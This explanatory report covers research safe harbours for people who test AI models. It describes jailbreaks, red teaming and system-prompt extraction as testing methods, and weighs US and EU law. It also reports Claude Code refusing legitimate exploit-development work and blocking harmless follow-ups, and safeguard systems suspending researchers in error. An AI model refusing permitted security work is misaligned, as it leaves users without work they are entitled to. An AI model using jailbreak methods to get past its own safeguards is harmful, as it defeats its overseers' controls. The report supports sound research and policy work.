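# Research safe harbours in AI usage policies and the disclosure of model safety flaws

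## What is a research safe harbour, and why do people who test AI models want one?

A research safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who test its products for flaws, as long as they keep to stated rules. Software companies have made such promises for years, but AI companies have been slower to extend them to tests of how their models behave. An AI provider (a company that develops a model and offers it to users) publishes a usage policy, which sets out what people may use the model for. Usage policies forbid users to elicit harmful output, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. Safety tests conflict with this rule because testers can only find out whether a model refuses a harmful request by making that request.

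Researchers who test a model's safeguards can break the company's rules by doing so. One way to test them is with a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, pointed out that companies' policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. Under the version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) effective 29 October 2025, anyone who circumvents the company's safeguards may lose access to its systems.

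Jailbreaking is one part of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. A red team testing a model looks for model safety flaws, which are weaknesses in how the model or its safeguards behave. A chatbot that should refuse to write a threatening letter to someone's former partner, but sometimes writes one, has a model safety flaw. An infrastructure vulnerability, by contrast, is a conventional security fault in the provider's websites, servers or software, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's chat history. The distinction matters because companies have long protected people who report infrastructure vulnerabilities, but have given far less protection to people who report model safety flaws.

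Safe harbours cover "good-faith" research, which the US Department of Justice defines as testing that aims to find or fix a security flaw, avoids harm to anyone, and serves mainly to improve safety. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) extends that definition to cover any unwanted behaviour that a usage policy normally disallows. People still disagree about who should decide whether a test qualifies.

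A safe harbour can be legal or technical. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend or restrict the researcher's account. The legal promise comes from software security, and the technical one is largely a response to the way people use AI models.

### The software precedent

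Reporting a fault in someone else's software used to be a legal risk. HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other organisations, argues that many anti-hacking laws are outdated and so broad that even an honest tester could be liable. Longpre and colleagues cite legal threats and lawsuits against academics going back to 2001.

The industry responded by inviting outsiders to look for flaws. A vulnerability disclosure programme gives outsiders a published channel for reporting flaws and rules for finding them. A bug bounty also pays for reports that qualify. Google pays more than 12 million dollars a year in bounties, according to a talk by Longpre (2024), *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. Most programmes expect coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports the flaw privately and agrees with the company when to publish, usually after about 90 days.

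In a safe-harbour statement, a company declares in advance that it regards good-faith research as authorised and will not take the researcher to court. HackerOne's standard text, from October 2022, sets three conditions that also matter in the debate over AI. Protection applies by default, without the researcher first having to accept special terms. The company may not decide on its own that a test fell short of good faith. It also may not withdraw protection because of a later disagreement. HackerOne sells these programmes and so has an interest in promoting them, but it lists General Motors, John Deere, the US Postal Service and Britain's Ministry of Defence among the organisations that offer safe harbour. The US Department of Justice and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recommend the practice.

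All of this concerns legal action, which is often most of what a software tester fears, because the tester can frequently buy the device or install the program and take it apart at home. Testing most of the leading AI models requires an account on the provider's servers, which the provider can close without going to court. Longpre and colleagues stress that AI providers control who gets access, unlike earlier services such as search engines, which anyone can query anonymously. Researchers also rarely use an account for only one project, so a researcher who loses it over a red-teaming study loses it for every other study that depends on the same model.

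### How model flaws differ from software bugs

Even a provider that wanted to copy the software arrangements wholesale would find that they fit badly in three places.

Model flaws are probabilistic. A developer can usually reproduce a conventional bug by following the reporter's steps, but a model may refuse a request once and comply when the same request is sent again. A single transcript therefore shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. *MasterKey* (2023), a study of jailbreaks across several companies' chatbots, collected 85 existing jailbreak prompts and reported their results as percentages. It found none that worked consistently against Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing Chat. Longpre noted in his talk that providers also keep changing models and safeguards after release, so a provider may examine a different system from the one a researcher tested a month earlier.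 Outsiders also often cannot tell whether a request was refused by an input filter, the model, or the user interface.

Providers are also rarely able to patch a model flaw completely. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the hole has closed, but training a model to resist a known jailbreak does not rule out a reworded version. People who evaluate safeguards therefore tend to measure how much effort it takes to get past them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out a procedure in which a red team tries to get a fixed set of harmful requests past the safeguards, producing a curve for each tester that shows the effort required. The provider then asks whether that effort is enough to deter the people it worries about. Providers' public claims are similarly comparative. In June 2026, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, Anthropic said that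 testers had found the safeguards on its newest models "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". It added that nobody had yet developed a universal jailbreak against them (one that works across a wide range of prohibited requests), though neither claim implies that jailbreaks no longer work.

The same flaw also often affects several providers' models. A software bug is usually confined to one company's product, unless it is in a shared component, but a jailbreak is more likely to work on several companies' models because they are built and trained in similar ways. In June 2026, the US government acted against Anthropic over weaknesses in its models that Amazon had flagged. The security specialist Alex Stamos, who had talked to technical staff involved, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles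 cyber defenders* (2026). A researcher who finds a shared flaw has to decide whom to tell. Longpre described people hunting for the email addresses of individual employees at each company, without knowing who else was using the affected models. A safe harbour from one provider is also of limited use here, since confirming that a flaw is shared means testing the models of companies that have not offered one.

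### How providers enforce their usage policies

Enforcement starts with a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The provider also tracks repeated high-risk requests. According to the developer documentation that OpenAI had online in late 2026, the company sorts incoming GPT-5 requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. A business that serves many users can attach an identifier to each of them, so that OpenAI can cut off one person without affecting the others. OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier.

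Similar rules apply to cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, also in the version online in late 2026, users can temporarily lose access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. An entire organisation can lose access if it has not labelled its users. OpenAI concedes on the same page that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research because it is still calibrating them, and it tells customers to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI also uses milder measures. According to a help page from around the release of GPT-5.6, a high volume of risky-looking requests can lead to extra checks on everything an account sends, including requests unrelated to security or biology. OpenAI says there that a notice of this sort does not by itself mean that the user has broken the policy. It can permanently close an account if violations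 continue after a warning, but the user can appeal.

Many of these systems track the volume of requests. Because a model's answers vary, a careful tester has to send the same forbidden request many times and in many forms to estimate how often the safeguards fail. Someone who asks one dangerous question and happens to get an answer leaves much less to detect, so a volume threshold may well make the diligent tester look worse than the occasional abuser.

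The content of the request does not settle the matter either, since the tester and the abuser type the same words. They differ in intent and in what they do with the answer, and the provider sees neither. This problem is hardest in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off researchers whose work with Claude might have helped develop a dangerous pathogen. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the company did not know whether they meant harm, because the same experiments can lead to a vaccine. It acted on a pattern of behaviour in which the users hid where they were and obscured the purpose of their work. Concealment is a reasonable but imperfect warning sign, because a tester who opens a new account after a ban to finish a study is also hiding something.

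Providers reverse some of these decisions. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated on 23 July 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of the number appealed. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3 per cent. The figures cover every sort of violation, including use from countries Anthropic does not serve, and do not count researchers separately. They show that tens of thousands of bans were mistaken, or at least were bans the company would not defend.

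### Researchers who lost access

The best-known early case involved Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen and the writer Gary Marcus tested whether the system reproduced copyrighted images, and in January 2024 they published their results as evidence of a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or justification. Longpre and colleagues report that unrefunded fees from such suspensions quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also added a clause to its terms for users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen co-wrote the Longpre paper, so this account is partly his own.

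The same paper states that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended accounts during public-interest research, though Midjourney did so most often. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check them. *MasterKey* provides a little independent evidence that account suspensions affect research. Its researchers left Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, out of their comparison partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension and partly because they had too few prompts in Chinese.

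The clearest case in 2025 involved Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker with about 93,000 followers on X. According to Coinlive's *OpenAI Banned Then Unbanned AI Hacker Pliny*, OpenAI deactivated Pliny's OpenAI account on 1 April, citing violent activity and weapons creation, and restored it by the end of the day. Coinlive relied on screenshots Pliny posted, so the evidence is not strong.

Most of the 2026 cases involve security professionals who were using a model to examine other things, not testing the model itself. They are relevant here because they ran into the same enforcement systems as people who test models. In April, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, found that it refused to continue with exploit development. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that if Claude had judged anything earlier in a conversation to be a violation, even a harmless follow-up could fail, and the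 researcher had to start again. Anthropic acknowledged that its new protections might catch legitimate defensive work, and offered a form for requesting an exemption. The refusals hurt because AI agents help red teams research and write trial code much faster, as the red teamer Graham Helton explains in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post named after the error message.

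Formal permission did not always help. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme grants authorised exceptions, which allow a named person, account or project to do what the ordinary rules forbid. In August 2026, five researchers told the news site TechCrunch that they had lost this access. OpenAI blamed a technical error, according to a summary in SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*.

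The most fully reported case began on 23 October 2026, when OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j. About two days earlier, log4j had posted about taking full control of their own Samsung television to see what data it collected. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* confirms that log4j had used OpenAI's tools on the television, though log4j denied using them to find or exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI's email gave the reason only as "Cyber Abuse" and named no specific activity, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), and log4j estimated the loss at about 500 dollars. The OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni then said publicly that such blocks were largely accidental and that the company's coding tool did not prohibit reverse engineering, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic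 AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. After eleven days, OpenAI restored the account and apologised, saying it had been "incorrectly deactivated", according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). OpenAI has not confirmed what triggered the ban, so the link to the television remains log4j's inference.

Pliny and log4j both had an audience when they complained, and so did Peter Steinberger, a well-known software developer who is not a safety researcher. Anthropic suspended his Claude account in April 2026 over "suspicious signals" and reinstated it within hours, according to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*. It is much less clear how unknown users fare. CafeF relays unverified claims from two users. One said OpenAI rejected an appeal in under an hour with a form letter, and the other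 said several appeals got an account back in about twenty minutes.

### How strong is the evidence of deterrence?

There is good evidence that providers have suspended people for testing models, but little evidence of how much research this has prevented. The cases above in which people lost access while testing a model's own behaviour involve two named individuals, one research team that dropped a chatbot from its study, and an unstated number of anonymous researchers at three companies.

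Most of the remaining evidence is researchers' accounts of their own caution, which Longpre and colleagues gathered from informal discussions among themselves and with peers. Some researchers wait for someone else to go first, then copy what that person got away with. Some choose milder attacks, or stay with text when images would be more provocative. Others share results only with close contacts because they do not know what they are allowed to publish. Longpre added in his talk that researchers without connections at the big laboratories worry most, and that some fear hurting their chances of a job there.

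The paper acknowledges that this sample includes only people who chose to do safety research and leaves out anyone the legal uncertainty had already put off. The sample therefore probably understates the deterrence. On the other hand, the authors were campaigning for a safe harbour when they collected these impressions, and they note that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

Later documents add less evidence than their number suggests. The 2025 policy brief by Klyman and colleagues comes from many of the same people and draws on the same experience. About 350 researchers and advocates signed the group's open letter of March 2024, which shows wide agreement with the proposal but doesn't record how many of them had held back from a study. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still treats retaliation and account suspension as current risks and recommends that companies explicitly commit to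 avoiding both, but it does not measure either risk.

I think the best available evidence would normally come from what people do instead, and there is at least some of it here. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that much red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and run on their own machines, where no provider can close their account. Two years later, the security consultant Matt Brown said that the restrictions on commercial assistants were pushing him to buy hardware and run other models himself. He used one of them, the downloadable GLM 5.3, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor. Brown could do his work with a substitute, but someone who wants to know whether the safeguards around ChatGPT or Claude hold cannot, because those safeguards run only on the provider's servers.

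## What does the law forbid, protect and require?

A researcher in the United States who tests a commercial model in breach of its provider's terms runs three legal risks. The provider could sue for breach of contract. The provider or a prosecutor could invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Someone could also bring a claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Prompting a public model in breach of its terms very plausibly breaks the contract but probably violates neither statute, though the law is unsettled on both statutes.

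### Breach of contract

When users open an account, they agree to the provider's terms, which normally include the usage policy. A researcher who then jailbreaks the model breaks that agreement, and good motives are not usually a defence to breach of contract.

Breach of contract is legally the mildest of the three risks. It is not a crime, and a provider that wants compensation generally has to sue and prove its losses. A few hundred harmful answers that the researcher never passes on cost the provider next to nothing. A large automated study may cost more, because every answer takes computing power. In practice, though, a provider seldom needs to sue, because it can close the researcher's account.

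The best official evidence on this point is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). In it, the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, reviewed researchers' complaints about AI companies and concluded that the companies' terms of service, and their enforcement of those terms, were what restricted the research. A lawyer for copyright owners similarly argued at the hearing that if researchers drop projects for fear of breaking a service's terms, an exemption from copyright law will not change that.

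The contract risk is also the easiest of the three to remove, because the provider wrote the terms and can waive them for researchers at any time.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It also lets people who suffer certain losses sue. For years lawyers disagreed about whether someone could "exceed" their access merely by breaking a website's terms, a reading that would have made many ordinary internet users criminals.

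The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own login to look up a licence plate in a police database in exchange for money. His department's rules forbade this, but he did have permission to use the database. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because a person exceeds their authorised access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

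A subscriber who asks a chatbot for malware is in a similar position. They use their own login and the same text box as everyone else, and the provider objects to what they asked for. On that reasoning, a CFAA claim over ordinary prompting looks weak.

The Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can. A provider could still argue that its safeguard classifier is a technical barrier and that a jailbreak gets the user past it. The obvious reply is that the model composes its answer on request, so nothing is stored behind the classifier for the user to reach. That reply is weaker if the test extracts something that already exists, such as the provider's hidden instructions to the model, and it fails if the test exposes another customer's data.

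Testing after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's servers after Facebook told it to stop, although breaking the terms of use alone would not have been a violation. The case predates *Van Buren*, but it is a greater concern for a researcher who opens a new account after an explicit ban than for one who has only ignored the usage policy.

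In 2024, OpenAI described the *New York Times*'s research on its model as "hacking" when it asked a court to dismiss the newspaper's copyright lawsuit, as Longpre and colleagues noted. OpenAI was defending itself and was not bringing a CFAA claim, so the episode is weak evidence about the law, but it helps explain why researchers' lawyers are nervous.

The CFAA applies much more clearly to exploiting infrastructure vulnerabilities. Congress wrote it to punish acts such as breaking into a provider's servers without permission. The same goes for directing a model with internet access to attack a third party's website, which the AI provider cannot permit because it doesn't own the site.

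### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

On 19 May 2022 the US Department of Justice instructed its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Legal News (2022) reported that federal prosecutors must follow this instruction and must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act. A prosecutor who wants to charge someone against that section's advice must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes needs approval.

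The Department of Justice (2022) defines good faith fairly strictly, requiring that finding or fixing a security flaw be the only purpose of the access. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner to keep quiet about it does not qualify, even if they call their work research.

Under a second, less noticed part of the policy, the department will also decline most cases in which a person only exceeded what a contract allowed, as Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explained. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* connects the changes outside security research to *Van Buren*.

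The Justice Department's 2022 policy does not change the statute. It has no effect on civil liability under the CFAA, as a legal analysis on JD Supra pointed out, so a provider can still sue. Nor does it bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own computer-crime laws. The department can also replace the policy, as it replaced the 2014 one. It is unclear how much changed in 2022, since Morrison Foerster describes the protection for security researchers as a longstanding informal position that the department had now put in writing.

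Whether the policy protects people who test AI models depends on what counts as a "security flaw or vulnerability". A jailbreak that gets working malware out of a model could fit those words. A test showing that a model gives worse career advice to women fits them much less easily, though it may matter just as much. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to clarify how the policy applied to AI and, when it received no further guidance, published a voluntary safe harbour for companies to adopt.

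I think the less-noticed part of the policy is more useful to AI safety researchers, because it applies whether or not biased or harmful output is a security flaw. A person who broke a usage policy but otherwise used the model like any other customer seems only to have breached a contract. This part of the policy protects only against federal charges, and only in "most" such cases.

### The copyright petition of 2024

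Section 1201 is a less obvious concern. Congress passed it in 1998, when digital technology had made perfect copies cheap, to give legal support to the locks that copyright owners put on their works. The section forbids people to "circumvent" a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing a measure means decrypting, bypassing, removing or disabling it, or doing something similar, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in ordinary operation, it requires people to supply information or go through a process, with the owner's authority, to get at the work, and the standard example is a password.

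AI systems contain software, which can be copyrighted, so researchers feared that getting around a chatbot's safeguards might count as breaking a digital lock under section 1201. Congress lets the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions from that section every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that section 1201 is hurting lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will in the next three years.

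Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let people circumvent access controls on generative AI models in order to study bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy supported him but asked for a broader exemption, which came to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including tests for discrimination, copyright infringement, sexual imagery and other harmful output. A group of academics led by Kevin Klyman, including Longpre, also filed in support. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research. Prosecutors must consult the computer crime section before they bring CFAA charges, so its letter is also mildly reassuring about prosecution.

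ACT, an association of app companies, opposed the proposal, as did the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs and a coalition called Joint Creators II. They thought it was far too broad. Manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for AI systems might let people break the locks on films. They also said supporters had not identified any actual lock, since the real obstacle was contracts. They thought it was too early to settle the matter through a copyright exemption while lawmakers were still working on AI.

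Perlmutter recommended refusing the exemption, though she agreed with the researchers that their work was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She narrowed the proposal to generative AI systems that people use over the internet, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, to match the evidence. She found that section 1201 probably applied to none of the three barriers the researchers had described.

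The first barrier was the account login, which researchers passed with valid passwords, even when they opened new accounts after a ban. Breaking into a login system could violate section 1201, but most federal trial courts that have considered the point have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the owner has not authorised the use. In a 2004 New York case, for example, the court noted that the defendant had entered a genuine password issued by the plaintiff. Perlmutter added that section 1201 did not forbid the conduct, but that she was not approving of it.

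Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, were an even poorer fit. A user gets past a rate limit by waiting, not by unlocking anything. Some of the supposed circumvention was spacing requests out, which OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do.

The safeguards matter most for red teaming. Perlmutter found that they do not effectively control access to a work, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through them in normal use and nobody needs special information to use the system. Even if they did control access, a jailbreak prompt would probably not circumvent them, because as far as the evidence showed, the system processes it like any other prompt. The user may defeat the safeguard's purpose, but does not disable or remove it. What happens to the user next depends on how the company interprets its terms of service.

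She was also unimpressed by the evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. The *MasterKey* researchers had left out Baidu's chatbot partly because of account suspensions, but never said that copyright law had put them off. Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned during his work on copied images, had opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those too, but there was no sign that it had threatened him under section 1201. The supporters could not name any study that a researcher had abandoned because of the section.

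The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed and supported one. It accepted most of Perlmutter's legal analysis, except on prompts that extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a provider gives it. A provider may train a model not to reveal these instructions, and the NTIA argued that tricking the model into revealing them circumvents a lock. It also gave more weight to academics who said section 1201 discouraged them, because a violation can carry heavier penalties than a breach of contract.

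I find Perlmutter more convincing on ordinary jailbreaks, because it is hard to say what copyrighted work the user has gained access to. The NTIA's argument is stronger for system prompts, which exist before the user arrives and which the provider has tried to keep hidden. Copyright might not protect a short prompt, but some are long. Under section 1201, a cautious researcher has more reason to worry about publishing a hidden prompt than about showing that a model will write a phishing email.

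As a fallback, the NTIA asked the Copyright Office to interpret the existing exemption for good-faith security research as covering some AI trustworthiness research, on the theory that biased or infringing output could itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Justice Department's policy is ambiguous on the same point. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. The exemption also applies only to lawfully acquired devices, or to systems whose owner has authorised the work, so it would not cover research on a chatbot hosted on an unwilling company's servers. She said she would have serious reservations about authorising any research on other people's servers, given the risk of abuse and the computing costs to companies.

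Levy reported in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that the Library of Congress accepted Perlmutter's recommendation, and the final rule took effect on 28 October 2024 without the exemption. However, her detailed official opinion was that the researchers probably didn't need one. She also warned that granting it could backfire by implying that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law. Courts are free to disagree with her, and she stressed throughout that the record was thin. Still, a researcher facing a section 1201 claim over jailbreak prompts would want to show the judge her analysis.

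The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office published its proposals on 28 October 2026 and sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to file evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The office's overview identifies only repair among the subjects of those classes, so it doesn't show whether AI research is being considered again. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review. Security researchers can therefore expect to keep their current exemption until October 2030, if the Librarian agrees.

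### The EU's promise to outside evaluators

In the European Union, some AI companies have promised in writing not to punish people who test their models. The promise is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

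Signatories agree to keep monitoring their models after release, which includes giving "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access. The evaluators should get the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers) where one exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This last provision is unusually generous because it lets evaluators study what a model can do without having to jailbreak it first. A company doesn't have to provide this access for a model that meets the code's criteria for being as safe as another model, or safer.

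Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. That covers both lawsuits and account bans. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission;
- do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and, if they do come across such data, collect only what they need, do not pass it on, and delete it as soon as they legally can;
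- do not deliberately use the access to do anything that seriously endangers the public;
- do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others, although publishing under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under the final condition, the company's procedure also may not let it delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, less than the roughly 90 days that software researchers customarily allow. The exception could make much of this limit ineffective, though, because a company will often be able to argue that publishing a working jailbreak increases risk.

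The protection is narrow. The chapter covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the European Commission's category for the most advanced ones. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The people who led the drafting expected the rules to apply to between five and fifteen companies, although they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. A company that has not signed has no obligations to evaluators under this clause. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign.

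Under the code, companies are to publish criteria for choosing among evaluators who apply, and the promise most naturally covers the people they choose. A student who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary subscription would have trouble claiming it. Someone studying bias in a hiring tool might too, because the access is for studying systemic risks. The clause names nobody to decide whether an evaluator broke a condition, so the company will presumably judge that itself, at least initially.

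Even so, this is a stronger commitment than anything in the American documents. It covers account bans as well as lawsuits, protects publication as well as testing, and specifies how long a company can keep someone quiet. An evaluator who loses an account may not be able to enforce the commitment personally, since the company made it as a way of complying with the AI Act. But retaliation would give the regulator a reason to ask whether the signatory is following the code.

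### When the company's permission is not enough

A provider can waive its contract and authorise people to use its own computers, but it cannot make a crime legal. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. Under Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978, it is an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. Someone who prompts an image model to find out whether it will produce such an image may commit the offence if the model complies. The company's written permission would not help them, and its own staff face the same problem when they test the model.

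In November 2025 the UK government proposed a way around this in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate such material. Only the state can give this permission, and it would cover only those whom ministers had authorised. An independent researcher who ran the same test without authorisation would still risk prosecution.

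The same limit applied to the American copyright petition, where it got little attention. The Hacking Policy Council gave synthetic child abuse material as one example of harmful output that researchers might need to test for. An exemption from section 1201 would have removed one possible copyright claim but would not have changed any criminal law on such images.

### Should legislatures protect testers?

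Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act on AI research, since she lacked the power to address the problem herself. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) had already written a memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. It proposed that Congress amend two pieces of legislation.

One was the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill to give researchers more access to social media companies' data. Section 9 would create a safe harbour for research on social media platforms. The authors thought the wording probably left out services such as OpenAI's, and asked Congress to extend it to generative AI. They also wanted AI companies to share basic data about their platforms with researchers.

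The other was the annual defence budget law. For the 2024 financial year, Congress had told the Defense Department to set up a bug bounty for the AI models it was adopting, but the programme covered only security vulnerabilities. The memo's draft text would add "unsafe model behaviors" and have the department's contracts allow for participation in the bounty. This would help with the models the military buys, but would not protect someone who tests a consumer chatbot on their own account.

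The best argument for legislation is that companies have had the chance to protect researchers voluntarily and mostly haven't. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Nearly a year later, according to the memo, few had kept the promise. Klyman and colleagues also report that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government made them. This is hard to check because the companies are not named, but it is plausible, since a company's lawyers would see an obvious risk in giving up the right to sue and have no legal reason to accept it.

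Unlike any company, a statute could also protect researchers from lawsuits by third parties, and bind state as well as federal prosecutors if Congress chose to override state law. It could cover every provider at once, which matters when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. A single exemption would not be enough, however. The memo concedes that a copyright exemption would have left researchers exposed under the CFAA.

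The most serious difficulty with a statutory safe harbour is deciding whom to protect. A company can start by promising protection to a few trusted researchers, and correct the promise within weeks if abusers take advantage. Congress would have to write a definition of good faith that works for research on bias, malware and biological weapons, and would then be stuck with it for years. The memo understates the risk when it argues that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and only research done under strict rules would get protection. Strict rules reduce the risk of misuse but don't remove it, because people with fewer resources than a foreign adversary might also misuse a published jailbreak, and an abuser can claim to be a researcher.

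Supporters of voluntary promises can also point out that the Justice Department changed its policy on software researchers after companies had adopted safe harbours and security researchers had campaigned for years. Cohen presents HackerOne's AI framework as the same kind of groundwork, and says that companies are deploying AI faster than legal frameworks can adapt. HackerOne benefits if companies adopt its framework, but the history supports its argument. The counterargument is that software researchers could often work on their own copies while they waited for legal protection, whereas people testing ChatGPT or Claude don't have that option.

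I think the case for a statute is strongest where private promises cannot work, as with tests that would otherwise be crimes and legal claims by people other than the provider. It is weaker for ordinary jailbreak research, where the CFAA and section 1201 probably do not apply and researchers mostly fear losing their accounts. A law that only blocked lawsuits would still let the provider ban a researcher. Congress would also have to forbid such bans, which signatories of the EU code have promised not to impose on the evaluators they choose.

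## What would a full safe harbour promise, and what speaks against it?

A full safe harbour would promise researchers protection from legal action by the provider and from account bans. In March 2024 Longpre and 22 colleagues drafted wording for both promises and asked AI companies to adopt it voluntarily. The promises would cover research into any flaw in an AI system, including any output that the usage policy prohibits. Someone testing whether a chatbot will produce racist abuse would have the same protection as someone testing whether it will write malware.

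### The two promises of the 2024 proposal

Under the legal promise, a company would neither threaten nor bring legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws, and would not bring a section 1201 claim over bypassed safeguards. It would also waive, for that research only, any of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the work was done in good faith. The waiver probably matters most, because a provider could most easily sue for breach of contract. Covering threats also helps, because a letter from a company's lawyers can end a project even if no court would have stopped it.

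The technical promise is less strict, because the company would only have to "make all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts engaged in good-faith research. This allows for automated systems that sometimes suspend the wrong person. When that happened, the company would have to offer a transparent appeal and restore the account if the research turned out to be in good faith. It could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It would also have to run an access programme in which independent reviewers assessed proposals openly and promptly.

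Reid Southen's dispute with Midjourney shows why researchers want both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him and added a legal threat to its terms. A legal safe harbour would have dealt with the threat, but Midjourney could still have closed every account he opened. A technical safe harbour alone would have kept his account open, but he would not have known whether publishing would lead to a legal claim.

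The researcher takes on duties in return, most of them familiar from software security. They must test only systems the company has put in scope, and report flaws promptly. They must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would break the law. They may not invade people's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or spoil the product for other users. If a test exposes someone else's data, the researcher must stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

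In late January 2024, OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the authors still found the safe harbour's scope unclear.

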